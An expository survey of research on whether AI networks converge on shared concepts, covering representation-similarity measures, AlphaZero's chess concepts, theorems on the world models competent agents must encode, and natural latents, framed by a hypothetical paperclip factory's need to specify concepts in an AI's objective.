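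For the pair with an overlap of 0.135, the figure fell to 0.008 when the collection grew to 15 million images. With one neighbour instead of ten, the overlap fell from 0.058 to 0.001. Pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models kept overlaps between 0.35 and 0.62 in the same enlarged collections, so a larger collection doesn't make agreement impossible.

The score did stay steady when the number of neighbours grew with the collection, at one neighbour for every hundred images. In a collection of 15 million images, each neighbourhood then contains 150,000. Koepke and colleagues conclude that vision and language networks share broad categories but organise the details differently.

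Shi and colleagues object that a fixed number of neighbours covers a shorter distance as more images are added, so at least part of the fall comes from comparing the networks at a finer scale. In their test, median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 images to 0.0085 with 16,384. Overlap between language models that differed only in their random starting point hardly changed. The two groups disagree more about terminology than about the facts. Both find stable agreement between vision and language models on coarse groupings, but not on finer ones.

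The limited agreement between vision and language networks might be due to captions, which leave out most of what a photograph contains. Koepke and colleagues had a language model write descriptions of up to 500 words for pictures from ImageNet, a standard collection sorted into a thousand classes. Agreement rose with description length up to somewhere between 100 and 250 words, after which more detail made little difference. At that length, CKA between vision and language networks was 83–92% of its level between two vision networks. On a stricter measure, which ranks the distances between all pairs of pictures, the figure was only 51–58%.

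They also checked whether newer language models continue the trend from 2024. The newer models partly follow it when judged by how well they predict text. But when they are judged by tests of reasoning and general knowledge, the old trend line predicts their scores worse than guessing their average would.

The owners of the paperclip factory need two networks to classify hairpins, plastic clips and anything else a machine might make instead of paperclips in the same way. This matters more to them than whether both networks separate stationery from fruit, which is a broader distinction.

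### Who is near whom, and how far away

Gröger and colleagues had compared a local measure with global ones, but the measures also differed in the information they used. Nearest-neighbour overlap uses only the identity of the neighbours, whereas CKA uses the strength of every similarity. In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* by You, Jang and colleagues separated these two differences.

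For a global measure that ignores distances, they used the minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that joins all the items. In the six-item example, network A's tree joins paperclip to hairpin, hairpin to apple, apple to pear, pear to cat, and cat to dog. Network B's tree runs through the animals before the fruit. The trees share three of their five lines, an overlap of 0.6.

They then made both the tree measure and the neighbour measure stricter by requiring distances to agree as well. A shared line or neighbour counts in full only if both networks give it the same relative length. Otherwise it counts for

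$$\exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A-\log d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where a smaller $\tau$ means a stricter test. If the lengths differ by 10%, the line counts for 0.91 with $\tau=1$, for 0.39 with $\tau=0.1$, and for almost nothing with $\tau=0.01$.

Without the distance requirement, all 204 pairs of vision and language models agreed significantly on both measures, and the agreement generally rose with model size. As the requirement became stricter, both scores fell at nearly the same rate, to 39% and 35% of their original values at $\tau=0.1$ and to under 6% at $\tau=0.01$. The trend with model size also flattened. You et al. conclude that networks converge on which items are related, locally and globally, but much less on the distances between them.

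The global half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks. Shi and colleagues point out that a minimum spanning tree always contains the line from each item to its nearest neighbour. In the six-item example, the trees share only the three nearest-neighbour lines, and the lines joining one group to another all differ. In real pairs of models, nearest-neighbour lines made up about 88% of the shared lines. The remaining lines matched more often than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues could not establish that these matches increased with model size.

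The distance half has held up better. The networks order some pairs differently, so the difference is not just one network stretching the scale. Shi and colleagues tested for such stretching. After they allowed for a simple change of units, a more flexible stretch explained a further 0.04% or 0.12% of the difference in the median pair, depending on the layer, and less than 10% in every pair.

### From shared neighbours to shared concepts

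If networks represent the same attributes of things but weight them differently, one would expect them to have the same neighbours at different distances. Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) develop this explanation in *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*. In their model, each object has a few attributes out of a long list, and a network's activity for the object is roughly the sum of one direction for each attribute it has. Two networks may both represent a paperclip as metal, small and used with paper. If one gives more weight to being metal and the other to being used with paper, their distances will differ, but objects that share many attributes will still be neighbours in both.

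Researchers trained sparse autoencoders on a range of models and compared the resulting features. The features typically agreed more across models than the models' raw activity did. This is more direct evidence about concepts than a similarity score for a whole layer, because a feature can correspond to something recognisable.

They also found that networks agree more about common words than rare ones. The disagreement shrinks roughly with the square root of a word's frequency, so a word four times as common has about half as much. Templeton and colleagues had needed larger dictionaries to find features for rarer things. Overall agreement between two models may therefore be weak evidence that they agree about paperclips, which come up far less often than cats.

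These measurements compare how networks arrange whole sets of items. They don't identify a concept of a paperclip and check that two networks share it. An arrangement doesn't include the boundaries between concepts, so two networks can both place the paperclip next to the hairpin even if only one treats them as the same kind of thing. The measurements also read a network's activity without changing it, so they provide evidence about what the network encodes but not about whether it uses that information.

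### Networks without human teachers

A simpler objection is that these networks agree because they all learned from people. Language models train on human writing. Some of the vision networks trained on human labels or captions, and even those that trained on photographs alone were trained on images people chose to take. If the networks all have a category for chairs, they may just have copied it from people.

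*Lessons from Convergent Evolution for AI Alignment*, a LessWrong post, distinguishes inherited similarities from those that evolved separately. According to the post, many animals have hooves because they inherited them from a common ancestor, so the fact that hooves are widespread shows only that they do no great harm. Sharks and dolphins evolved their similar shapes separately, which is much better evidence that fast swimming favours that shape. Networks trained on human data are more like the hoofed animals, since their shared concepts may come from that data. Better evidence would have to come from systems that learned without it.

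AlphaZero is the best-known candidate for a network that learned human concepts without human examples. DeepMind gave it the rules of chess but no human games, and it became far stronger than any person by playing against itself. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues trained probes on its internal activity to look for concepts that human players use, such as material balance, king safety and threats. The probes could detect many of these, and did so more accurately as AlphaZero's training went on. However, AlphaZero began by trying every opening move and narrowed its choices, whereas recorded human chess began with a narrow range of openings and broadened over the centuries.

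The rules of chess don't mention king safety, so people and AlphaZero seem to have arrived at the concept separately. That is good evidence against the idea that networks have human concepts only when they copy them from people. But people and AlphaZero were playing the same game with the same objective, to win. A probe also shows only that AlphaZero encodes king safety, and AlphaZero might not use that information to choose its moves.

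In a 2025 paper in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Lisa Schut and colleagues searched AlphaZero for chess concepts that people lack. They looked for directions in the network's activity that distinguish the line of play it chose from lines it rejected. They kept a direction only if a weaker version of the network could learn it from example positions and if it seemed to be missing from human games. Then they gave four top grandmasters puzzles based on these concepts, showed them AlphaZero's moves, and tested them on new puzzles. All four improved. With so few players, it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from the concepts, but the result suggests that people can learn concepts they did not already have from a network.

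AlphaZero appears to have many of our chess concepts and some others. This fits the weaker hypothesis from the comments on Wentworth's 2021 announcement, that a capable system will have many useful abstractions, including ours. An owner who wanted to refer to king safety in an objective could probably find that concept in the network, but would also have to make sure that the objective didn't depend on an unfamiliar one instead.

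Chess is a small, closed domain, but in late 2025 a group at MIT made a similar comparison for matter, using nearly sixty scientific models. Some read molecules as strings of letters, some as graphs of atoms and bonds, and some as positions in three-dimensional space, while others work with proteins. Internally, the models arranged the same molecules in very similar ways. Models that predict the forces between atoms also became more alike as they became more accurate.

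Human descriptions can't explain much of this agreement, because a model that predicts forces has to match physics, and nobody labels its molecules with words like "useful" or "pretty". The models do share human choices about which substances to study and how to calculate their properties. On structures very unlike those in their training data, nearly all of the models still agreed, but only because their representations carried little information and barely distinguished one structure from another.

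### Convergence that depends on circumstances

*Convergent Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post from May 2026, extends the comparison with evolution. It proposes that learning systems arrive at the same abstractions when they face similar pressures in similar environments, much as sharks and dolphins evolved similar bodies. Squid are also fast predators in the same water, but they have no backbone and evolved a different body. Convergence can therefore be reliable within certain limits and fail outside them.

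Some of the pressures are very general. All computation uses resources, so every system gains by compressing what it stores. According to the post, almost any system that models the world can therefore be expected to treat an apple as a single object instead of tracking its atoms.

Aliens who shared only our physics would probably have concepts of arithmetic, geometry and causation. If they also lived at our scale, they would have something like our concepts of containers, tools and obstacles. They would probably have to study Earth or learn from human data to share our concepts of chairs, money and promises, and the concept of a paperclip seems to belong in this last group.

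The natural abstraction hypothesis explains convergence by the structure of the world, while the convergent version explains it by whatever the learners have in common. Most of the evidence so far fits both. Both predict agreement among networks with similar designs, data and training, so the useful evidence comes from networks that differ in at least one of these.

The post's main example is image recognition. An ordinary classifier labels a picture of an apple as an apple, as people do. But someone who knows how each pixel affects the classifier's scores can nudge every pixel in the direction that favours "toaster". Each change is too small to notice, but together they make the classifier label the picture a toaster with high confidence, while a person still sees an apple with perhaps a little noise. The classifier's category matched ours on natural photographs but stopped matching as soon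 as someone searched for a difference. Searching for the most apple-like image possible has a similar effect, even though nobody intends to deceive the classifier.

The post then describes classifiers that Stanislav Fort and colleagues trained on several versions of each picture at different resolutions, requiring the answers to be consistent. Fine noise tends to average out when a picture shrinks, so an attacker has to change the picture at every scale at once. The changes that fooled these classifiers often made sense to people. One attack turned a cloud into a mountain by adding a dark outline and using the white of the cloud as snow. Another turned an elephant into a dinosaur by colouring it green and giving it spikes. The post concludes that networks trained on internet images converge on human-like visual categories, but only if their design makes them respond consistently across scales.

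But later in 2024 Jie Zhang and colleagues found that randomness in the multi-resolution classifiers had kept the usual attacks from exposing their weaknesses. When they used attacks designed to get around this randomness, small changes to an image fooled the classifiers nearly every time. The clouds and elephants still suggest that a network's design can bring its categories closer to ours, but they don't show that the remaining differences are harmless.

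In the comments, a researcher sympathetic to natural abstractions questioned whether the two hypotheses differ. The commenter argued that the pressures that matter, to predict well and to use time and memory efficiently, are close to universal, so minds with different senses should still share many abstractions, even if each has some of its own. In the commenter's view, the hypothesis would be too weak to be interesting if convergence required more than those two pressures.

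Image classifiers are an awkward case for this reply, since training pushes them to predict labels accurately with limited resources and they still learn a category that noise can satisfy. A defender could answer that predicting a label is a very narrow task, and that such a category would be less useful to a system that had to predict what happens when someone bites the apple. That seems right, and it means that convergence depends partly on the breadth of a system's task. The pressure to save resources may also favour different concepts in different systems, because a computation that needs few resources in a brain may need many on a chip.

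Another exchange concerned what "similar" means. One reader argued that things form natural groups only if there is a natural way to measure how close they are. Two nearly black colours are close when measured by their red, green and blue light, but they can have opposite hues. The sympathetic commenter replied that information theory avoids the problem. If a scatter of dots comes from two sources, a smooth distortion can destroy the visible clusters, but one can still work out which source each dot probably came from. The reader was not persuaded that this makes any set of concepts privileged. The exchange is also relevant to the similarity measures, because stretching a network's space changes CKA but not the information in the network.

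The post focuses most on the concept of goodness. Some people think that Claude 3 Opus, a language model Anthropic released in 2024, acquired a fairly general concept of good in training. If that concept is natural, other capable systems may arrive at it too, and it may hold up when a system relies on it heavily. If systems converge on it only under narrow conditions, a system's concept could match ours in many cases and still fail under strong optimisation, as the apple did.

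Commenters gave reasons to expect the narrower outcome. One cited the view in evolutionary psychology that human moral instincts are adaptations to living in large groups of mostly unrelated people. If so, human cultures would share an idea of good that intelligent hive insects might not. Another replied that instincts determine what people want, not how they classify things, since people who are neither wholly selfish nor wholly selfless have concepts of both. The commenter who had defended natural abstractions also guessed that "good" is not one of them, though it might be a natural concept for a system that has to predict human behaviour.

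## Proofs about what a competent agent must encode, 2024–2026

Comparisons of trained networks can show that some systems share a concept, but they can't rule out a capable system that lacks it. A proof could, by showing that any agent good enough at its tasks must encode certain information, whatever its design and training. Several groups proved theorems of this kind between 2024 and 2026. The theorems concern what an agent encodes, and its owners need more than that to refer to a concept in its goal.

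### Which situations an agent has to tell apart

The theorems all develop one simple argument. An agent can act well in two situations that require different actions only if something inside it differs between them. If no task requires different actions in the two situations, the agent can treat them as the same without performing any worse.

Suppose the factory AI watches workers fill a crate with either paperclips or hairpins and close the lid. Later it sees only the closed crate. It must remember what went in if it has to predict whether an office supplier will accept the crate, but it doesn't need to if its only job is to load crates onto a truck.

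Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, puts a price on forgetting. Say the supplier accepts 90% of paperclip crates and 10% of hairpin crates, both kinds are equally common, and the AI bets on each one. If it remembers the contents, it wins 90% of its bets. If it doesn't, it wins 50%, which is 44% less than it could have had. More generally, suppose the right bets in two situations are opposite and each wins with probability at least $\tfrac12+\gamma$. If an agent has merged such situations, and the difference matters in a fraction $q$ of its tasks, its average loss is at least

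$$q\cdot\frac{2\gamma}{1+2\gamma}.$$

In the example, $\gamma$ is 0.4. If only one task in a million depends on the difference between paperclips and hairpins, the guaranteed loss is less than one part in two million, so an agent could perform extremely well without ever distinguishing the two.

Researchers in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from rewards, call this kind of merging state abstraction. In 2006 Lihong Li, Thomas Walsh and Michael Littman compared several standards for it. The strictest allows an agent to merge two states only if every action brings the same reward in both and leads to the same groups of states with the same probabilities. The loosest requires only that the same action be best in both. An AI whose only task is to fill a bin to a target weight can merge a paperclip with a nail of equal weight even under the strictest standard.

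An agent needn't have information about paperclips if none of its tasks depends on them. But a task can depend on paperclips without mentioning them. An AI that clears jams from the machines will do badly if it ignores how differently paperclips and nails behave.

The argument also has a gap, because it shows that an agent must separate cases but not that it must group them. An agent with unlimited memory could keep a separate record of every object it had ever seen and still do well on every task. Nayebi proves that two near-perfect agents with the same tasks must divide up situations the same way, apart from the labels they use, but only if neither keeps distinctions its tasks don't require. Limited memory gives real agents a reason to drop such distinctions, as in the earlier bit-counting example, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

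### The good regulator theorem

The idea that control requires a model is much older. In 1970 Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem in cybernetics, the study of control and communication, in a paper titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. A regulator here is anything that responds to a system to keep some outcome steady.

The title of Conant and Ashby's paper claims more than their theorem proves. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) explain in *General agents contain world models* that, under several strong assumptions, Conant and Ashby proved only that a regulator that makes the outcome as predictable as possible must respond to each state of the system with one fixed action. Conant and Ashby counted this assignment of actions to states as a model of the system, but the same action may be right in every state. For example, a bolt that holds a door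 shut in any wind would count as a model of the wind.

In 2021, Wentworth proposed a repair in which the regulator must store a summary of its observations before it learns which of many tasks it will face. If the tasks are varied enough, the summary must contain everything the observations reveal about the system's state. This is the crate example with many possible questions instead of one. The strength of the later theorems also depends on how varied the tasks are.

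### Recovering a model from an agent's choices

In 2024 Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt of Google DeepMind proved that if an agent keeps performing well under a wide enough range of changes in its surroundings, it must have learned an approximate causal model, meaning a model of what affects what. The 2025 paper keeps the environment fixed and varies the goals.

The environment in Richens and colleagues' theorem has a finite number of states, and the agent always sees which state it is in. It has at least two actions. Taking action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$ with a fixed probability $P$, and the agent can get from any state to any other. In the theorem, a world model is a table of estimates $\hat P$ of these probabilities.

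The simplest goal is a set of states that the agent should reach now, at the next step or eventually. A goal can also specify actions. Simple goals can be combined into a larger goal, either as a sequence in a fixed order or as alternatives. The larger goal's depth, $n$, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. In one of the paper's examples, a maintenance robot must either carry out a series of repairs on a broken machine or find an engineer and report the fault.

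The theorem assumes that the agent is competent at every goal up to depth $n$, meaning that its chance of success on each one is at least $1-\delta$ times that of the best possible agent, where $\delta$ is the failure rate. If the best possible agent would succeed 80% of the time and $\delta$ is 0.1, this agent must succeed at least 72% of the time. The theorem makes no assumption about how the agent works inside.

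The proof extracts the table from the agent's choices on a series of either-or goals. Suppose a researcher wants to find the agent's implicit estimate of how likely a bent wire is to be a good clip. The researcher picks a number $r$ and tells the agent to either press the red button, then bend ten wires and get at most $r$ good clips, or press the green button, then bend ten wires and get more than $r$. The agent can't affect how the wires turn out, so it should press the button for the more likely result.

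If $r$ is 0, that is almost certainly green, and if $r$ is 10, it is certainly red. The agent switches somewhere in between. Suppose the true chance of a good clip is 70%. The chance of at most six good clips is 35%, and the chance of at most seven is 62%, so a perfect agent switches to red at seven. The researcher can work out from this that the true chance lies between about 65% and 74%, without bending a wire or looking inside the agent.

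A less than perfect agent may switch a little early or late, which blurs the estimate. Richens and colleagues prove that the error satisfies

$$|\hat P-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For any failure rate below 1, the error shrinks as the agent masters longer sequences. Even an agent that usually fails must therefore have an accurate model if its failure rate stays below 1 on very long goals. The agent also doesn't have to be good at everything, since the proof uses only $n$ either-or goals.

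### Common events and rare ones

For example, an agent might have a failure rate of 0.1 on goals up to depth 51. That depth allows 25 attempts, because each attempt uses two steps of depth (get into position and act, then observe the result) and the button uses one.

| True probability $P$ | Largest possible error | Error as a multiple of $P$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.105 | 0.2 |
| 0.1 | 0.063 | 0.6 |
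| 0.01 | 0.021 | 2.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.0067 | 6.7 |

For an event with even odds, the probability estimate revealed by the agent's choices must fall between about 0.39 and 0.61. For a one-in-a-thousand event, the estimate could be anywhere from zero to nearly eight in a thousand. The agent would have to handle goals more than 2,200 steps deep to reduce the largest possible error to one in a thousand, the size of the probability itself.

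In 25 attempts, an event with a probability below about 2.7% will probably not happen at all. A perfect agent therefore answers these questions the same way whether a wire snaps once in a thousand bends or once in fifty, so its answers don't reveal how rare the event is. If its goal were to choose the likelier of two rare events, it would need to know more, but in some environments no goal of limited depth depends on which is likelier.

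The guarantee fails for objects the AI has almost never encountered. This is a problem for the factory's owners, because those objects, such as a paperclip made of a dozen atoms, are the ones that show whether the AI's category matches theirs.

The guarantee does not hold for agents that care only about the next step, which Richens and colleagues call myopic. Suppose such an agent must choose between two machines, one of which makes a good clip 70% of the time and the other 40%. It picks the better machine, but it would do the same if the figures were 20% and 10%. Its choice shows which machine is better but does not bound either probability. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that an agent can be perfect at every one-step goal while no procedure can recover even a rough value for any probability from its behaviour.

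They also tested the procedure in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. Every agent they trained failed completely on some goals, so none satisfied the theorem's assumption. The recovered tables were still accurate on average, and became more accurate as the agents learned to handle deeper goals. The theorem's conclusion seems to hold in practice when its assumption is only roughly true, at least in an environment this small.

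### Weaker assumptions

The assumption of uniform competence is stronger than it looks. *World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) considers agents that act only on the current state and the goal, without remembering the past. It proves that if such an agent is less than perfect, then for any failure rate below 1 there is some goal, perhaps a very deep one, on which the agent does worse. This can happen when small disadvantages compound. An agent that is 1% less likely than the best agent to complete each step is only about half as likely to complete 69 steps in a row.

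Lu and colleagues therefore look at one transition at a time. An agent that does well on goals that depend only on a particular transition must have a good estimate of that transition, even if its model of everything else is wrong. When the failure rate is small, the error shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ instead of $1/\sqrt n$. Their procedure for certifying a transition takes its true probability as an input and checks that the agent's choices fit it, so the procedure is useful only to someone who already knows that probability.

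The original theorem also assumes that the agent never acts at random and always sees the true state. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes both assumptions. An agent that acts at random must have a failure rate below one half, because otherwise it could choose buttons by coin toss and its choices would reveal nothing. The guarantee is also weaker, since with the same depth of 51 and failure rate of 0.1, the largest possible error for an event with even odds rises from 0.105 to about 0.19. For agents that don't act at random, Cifuentes also found that simpler questions work, such as whether the agent would rather bet on $r$ good clips in a row or on $s$ bad ones.

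The result for agents that can't see the true state holds even if every state looks the same to them. In the button example, the agent could press a button and then move at random, since it will eventually reach the bending machine and the goal has no deadline. It needs knowledge only to choose which button to press. An agent can therefore achieve a goal without ever knowing it has.

Cifuentes notes that this oddity comes from stating the goals in terms of true states. If the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it may not need to know anything about the underlying world. In the extreme case, every state looks the same to the agent, so no behaviour is better than any other and nothing can be learned from the agent's choices. As with AIXI, a goal about inputs differs from a goal about the world. An agent that only has to produce pictures of paperclips needs to know less about paperclips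 than one that has to make them.

### What has to be in memory

Richens and colleagues' theorem shows how to recover the model from an agent's behaviour. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) proves a result about the agent's internal memory. The agent is in one of several environments and isn't told which. Suppose two of them share a state that a successful agent can't avoid, and every action that is good there in one environment is bad in the other. Then an agent that does nearly as well as possible in both must have different memories in the two environments when it reaches that state.

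An agent doesn't have to remember every difference between two environments. If the same actions are good in both for every goal, it can treat the environments as interchangeable, however else they differ. Even when the sets of good actions differ, the agent may not need to tell the environments apart if one action works in both.

Yamin and colleagues illustrate this with a corridor that ends in a fork. The agent knows whether it should reach the upper or the lower end, but in half of the episodes the up and down controls are swapped. The only way to find out is to try one of them. The results were as follows:

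| Agent | Success rate | Accuracy of a probe for swapped controls, after a first try |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19% | 50% |
| Last few steps | 88% | 97% |
| Recurrent memory, states only | 75% | 97% |
| Recurrent memory, states and actions | 78% | 100% |

When an agent first arrived at the fork, a probe of its internal activity could not detect whether the controls were swapped, because the agent had no evidence yet. If the agent had a memory, the probe could detect whether they were swapped almost perfectly once the agent had tried a direction and come back.

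The success rates fit the theorem less well. An agent without memory could reach 50% by always picking the same control, but this one reached only 19%, apparently because the two environments kept pushing its training in opposite directions. A recurrent agent given the answer in its input reached only 78%, so training difficulties probably contributed as much as missing information to the other recurrent agents' failures.

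### Why "encoded" does not yield "represented"

These theorems show that a competent agent encodes a good deal about its environment, but not that it represents any of this in distinct internal states that it uses and that can be wrong.

The researchers supply the list of states. If they include "a good paperclip comes out", the procedure will return a probability for it, but the agent may divide up the world quite differently from the researchers. The agent also receives its goals in terms of this list, so the theorem assumes that it responds correctly to "make a good paperclip come out", which is what owners who don't know how to give their AI that goal were hoping to achieve. Matching one model's categories to another's requires a different kind of theorem.

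The procedure infers the model from the agent's choices, and an agent can choose correctly without having any part that corresponds to an entry in the table. A huge list of goals and situations, with the best action beside each, would pass every test in the proof. A researcher could recover all the probabilities from it, but no line in the list represents the chance that a wire will snap. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves the agent's behaviour encodes a world model but leaves open whether the agent uses one to plan.

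If an agent acts nearly as well as possible according to its own model, the same procedure recovers that model, even if it is wrong about the world. But this version of the result assumes that the agent has a model in the first place.

The theorem of Yamin and colleagues comes closer, because it is about internal states that the agent's behaviour depends on. But it only requires the agent's memory to differ in some way between two environments, and that difference could be spread over the whole memory and take a different form for each goal. Researchers can only learn how real networks organise information by training and examining them.

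### Planets without gravity

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a 109-million-parameter transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on ten million simulated solar systems to predict the orbits of planets. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in the planets' positions. Johannes Kepler could also predict orbits, by fitting ellipses to them. Isaac Newton explained the ellipses by a force that grows with the masses of the two bodies and weakens with the square of the distance between them. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether the network had learned Newton's law of gravity as well as how to predict orbits.

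Vafa and colleagues tested the network by giving it a little training on a new task and seeing how it filled in the rest. A network that already works in terms of masses, positions and velocities should easily learn anything that depends on them in a simple way. But after training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, this one predicted the others poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for the formula that best described its answers. They did this for five separate samples and got five different formulas, all nonsense. One made the force proportional to the cosine of the cosine of 2.19 times a mass. Three of the five left out distance altogether.

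They found something similar in networks that had learned the board game Othello from lists of moves. When asked to reconstruct the board, a network often put pieces in the wrong places, but the legal next moves were the same as on the real board. One would expect this from the argument about merging, since telling such boards apart doesn't help a network name a legal move at that moment. But two boards with the same legal moves now may allow different ones later, so a predictor that never made a mistake would need to keep them separate.

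In MIT's *Can large language models figure out the real world?*, Vafa explains that the study asked only whether AI has yet made the leap from predictions to world models, not whether it can.

In February 2026, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues replied in *From Kepler to Newton*, tracing part of the failure to how Vafa and colleagues had fed positions into the network. Vafa's team had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word, so the network had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It only partly succeeded, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. A network that can't measure distance reliably is unlikely to work out a force that depends on distance.

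Liu and colleagues gave their own networks plain numerical coordinates, adding some noise during training so that small errors would not build up. They then varied how many past positions each network was given. Networks given 100 positions encoded the shape of the ellipse almost perfectly and the force less well, which resembles Kepler's method. Networks given only two did the reverse, which resembles Newton's. The Kepler-like networks predicted better because their method is less sensitive to noise.

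So Vafa and colleagues' network may have lacked Newton's model partly because its task didn't require it. Fitting an ellipse predicts orbits well, and nothing in the training depended on forces. Predicting force was also a harder test than it looks. A planet's mass affects the force on it but barely affects its orbit around a much heavier sun, so a network given only positions can hardly infer the mass. But that can't explain formulas that leave out distance, since distance can be inferred from the positions.

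The reply also has limits. Liu and colleagues relied on linear probes, so their results show only what the networks encode. In their simulations the sun's pull was the same in every system, so the force depended only on the planet's position, whereas Vafa and colleagues had varied the masses. Liu and colleagues also had to know what to probe for. An owner who probed one of the long-memory networks for force would have found a rough version of it and might never have guessed that the network was fitting ellipses.

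### One picture, two networks

Akarsh Kumar and colleagues made a more direct comparison in 2025, using small networks that each draw a single picture by taking the coordinates of a point and returning its colour. Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures over many generations by choosing the parents of each new generation. Kumar and colleagues then trained other networks to reproduce the same pictures using gradient descent, the standard training method.

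The copies reproduced the pictures nearly perfectly, but the networks represented them very differently. In the bred network for a picture of a skull, changing one weight opened and closed the mouth and left the rest of the face intact. The trained copy's representation of the skull was fragmented, and changing a weight tended to distort unrelated parts of the picture together. Kumar and colleagues called this a fractured, entangled representation, and suggested that large models may have it too.

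One can object that the copy was trained only to produce one skull. It never had to draw the skull with its mouth open, so nothing in its training favoured representing the mouth as a unit. The bred network descended from a long line of networks that drew different pictures, and visitors may have favoured ancestors whose pictures changed in interesting ways. A large language model is trained on far more varied tasks than the copy was, and Templeton and colleagues found features in one that they could turn up and down, which is some evidence against a general fracture.

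The two skull networks are still a problem for any argument from competence alone. They produce practically the same output at every point, so no test of their output could show that one is better organised than the other. Yet adjusting a single weight in the bred network can open the skull's mouth, and the copy has no comparable weight.

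## Proofs about when a concept carries over from one mind to another, 2025–2026

Two models can make exactly the same predictions and have nothing in common internally. The American philosopher W. V. O. Quine discussed this problem in 1975 for scientific theories, which can match on everything anyone could observe and still describe different worlds.

Two methods of predicting the flips of a coin of unknown bias can give every sequence of flips the same probability, even though only the first has a variable for the bias. The first is to assume a hidden bias, equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and estimate it from the flips so far. The second is to imagine a bag with one ticket marked "heads" and one marked "tails". For each flip, you draw a ticket, then put it back with a new ticket of the same kind. After seven heads in ten flips, both methods put the chance of another head at 8/12.

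Unlike the theorems about competent agents, a theorem in *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) matches one model's variables with another's. It gives the conditions under which one agent can be sure that another agent's model contains the information in the first agent's concept, however different the two models are inside.

### Mediators and redundant variables

Suppose the factory's owners and their AI each have a probabilistic model of two observations, $X_1$ and $X_2$, such as a handful of objects from the top of a bin and another from the bottom. Wentworth and Lorell assume that both models give the same probability to every pair of handfuls. They also assume that each model's latent variables fully explain the connection between the handfuls, so someone who knew those variables would learn nothing more about one handful from seeing the other.

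A latent variable with this second property is a *mediator*. A coin's bias mediates between two batches of flips, because seeing the first batch doesn't help someone who already knows the bias predict the second.

A variable is *redundant* if either observation alone is enough to work it out. In a photograph of a bicycle, for example, the colour of the frame is roughly redundant across small patches of the frame.

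The first theorem is that a mediator $M$ determines any redundant variable $R$. The two observations are independent given the value of $M$. But you can work out $R$ from either observation, and the two answers always agree. Independent quantities can always agree only if neither varies, so $R$ has a single value for each value of $M$.

In practice both conditions hold only roughly. Let $H(R\mid M)$ be the average uncertainty about $R$, in bits, that remains for someone who knows $M$. Then

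$$H(R\mid M)\le \varepsilon_{\text{med}}+2\,\varepsilon_{\text{red}},$$

where $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is the number of bits that one observation still reveals about the other once $M$ is known, and $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}$ is the most uncertainty about $R$ that either observation leaves.

Wentworth and Lorell work through an example with the coin. Someone flips it 1,000 times and records the median, which is whether most flips came up heads, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The bias mediates exactly between the two batches, so $\varepsilon_{\text{med}}$ is zero. The median is nearly redundant because both batches usually have the same one, though they can differ if the bias is close to one half. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about ±0.03, so the median is in real doubt for about 6% of possible biases. The exact calculation gives $\varepsilon_{\text{red}}=0.058$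 bits. The theorem then guarantees that someone who knows the bias has at most about 0.12 bits of uncertainty about the median, and the true figure is about 0.04 bits.

The theorem also holds for the bag of tickets. After 1,000 draws, the number of "heads" tickets in the bag mediates between the first batch and the second, and it determines the first batch's median. So both models contain the median, although only one of them contains a bias.

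### Natural latents

A *natural latent* is a variable that is both a mediator and redundant. The standard example is the temperature of a gas. Any sizeable chunk of the gas gives nearly the same estimate of the temperature, so temperature is redundant. Once you know the temperature, knowing the exact state of one chunk gives you almost no further information about the state of a distant one, so temperature is also a mediator.

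By the second theorem, if the owners' concept is a mediator, they can be sure it is a function of the AI's latent variables, whatever those are, exactly when it is a natural latent. If it is a natural latent, the guarantee follows from the first theorem, since the AI's latent variables mediate and the owners' concept is redundant. For the converse, Wentworth and Lorell point out that the AI might use $X_1$ itself as its latent variable. This satisfies their assumptions, because someone who already knows the top handful can't learn anything more about it from the bottom one. The AI might equally use $X_2$. The owners' concept is a function of the AI's latent variable in both cases only if either handful alone determines it, which is what redundancy means.

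It follows that two natural latents for the same pair of observations determine each other. A natural latent also contains no more information than any other mediator. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect systems that must predict one thing from another through a narrow channel to end up using natural latents, though this is an intuition about learning and not part of the proof. The proof also implies that a concept that is natural over two observations will survive a change of ontology if the later theory predicts both equally well and explains their connection.

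A coin's exact bias doesn't satisfy strict redundancy, because no number of flips determines it to every decimal place. A weaker version requires only that each observation alone gives nearly as much information about the variable as both together. The bias comes close to satisfying this version, since a second batch of 1,000 flips adds only about half a bit to the information from the first.

*(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), by Wentworth and Lorell, presented a proof that whenever some variable satisfies the weaker, stochastic version, another variable satisfies the strict, deterministic one about as well. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* describes how two other researchers, Alfred and Jeremy, set out to understand and improve this proof. After about 20 hours, they found a fatal flaw in one step. A new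 proof followed in August 2026. The result is useful because the weaker kind of natural latent is fairly easy to look for in data.

### Testing "paperclip"

Whether "paperclip" is a natural latent depends on the evidence. Suppose that one of 16 machines, all equally likely, fills each bin in the factory. Eight of the machines make paperclips and eight make hairpins, and each has its own slightly different shape. Any handful from a bin reveals which machine filled it. Here is how three candidate concepts do:

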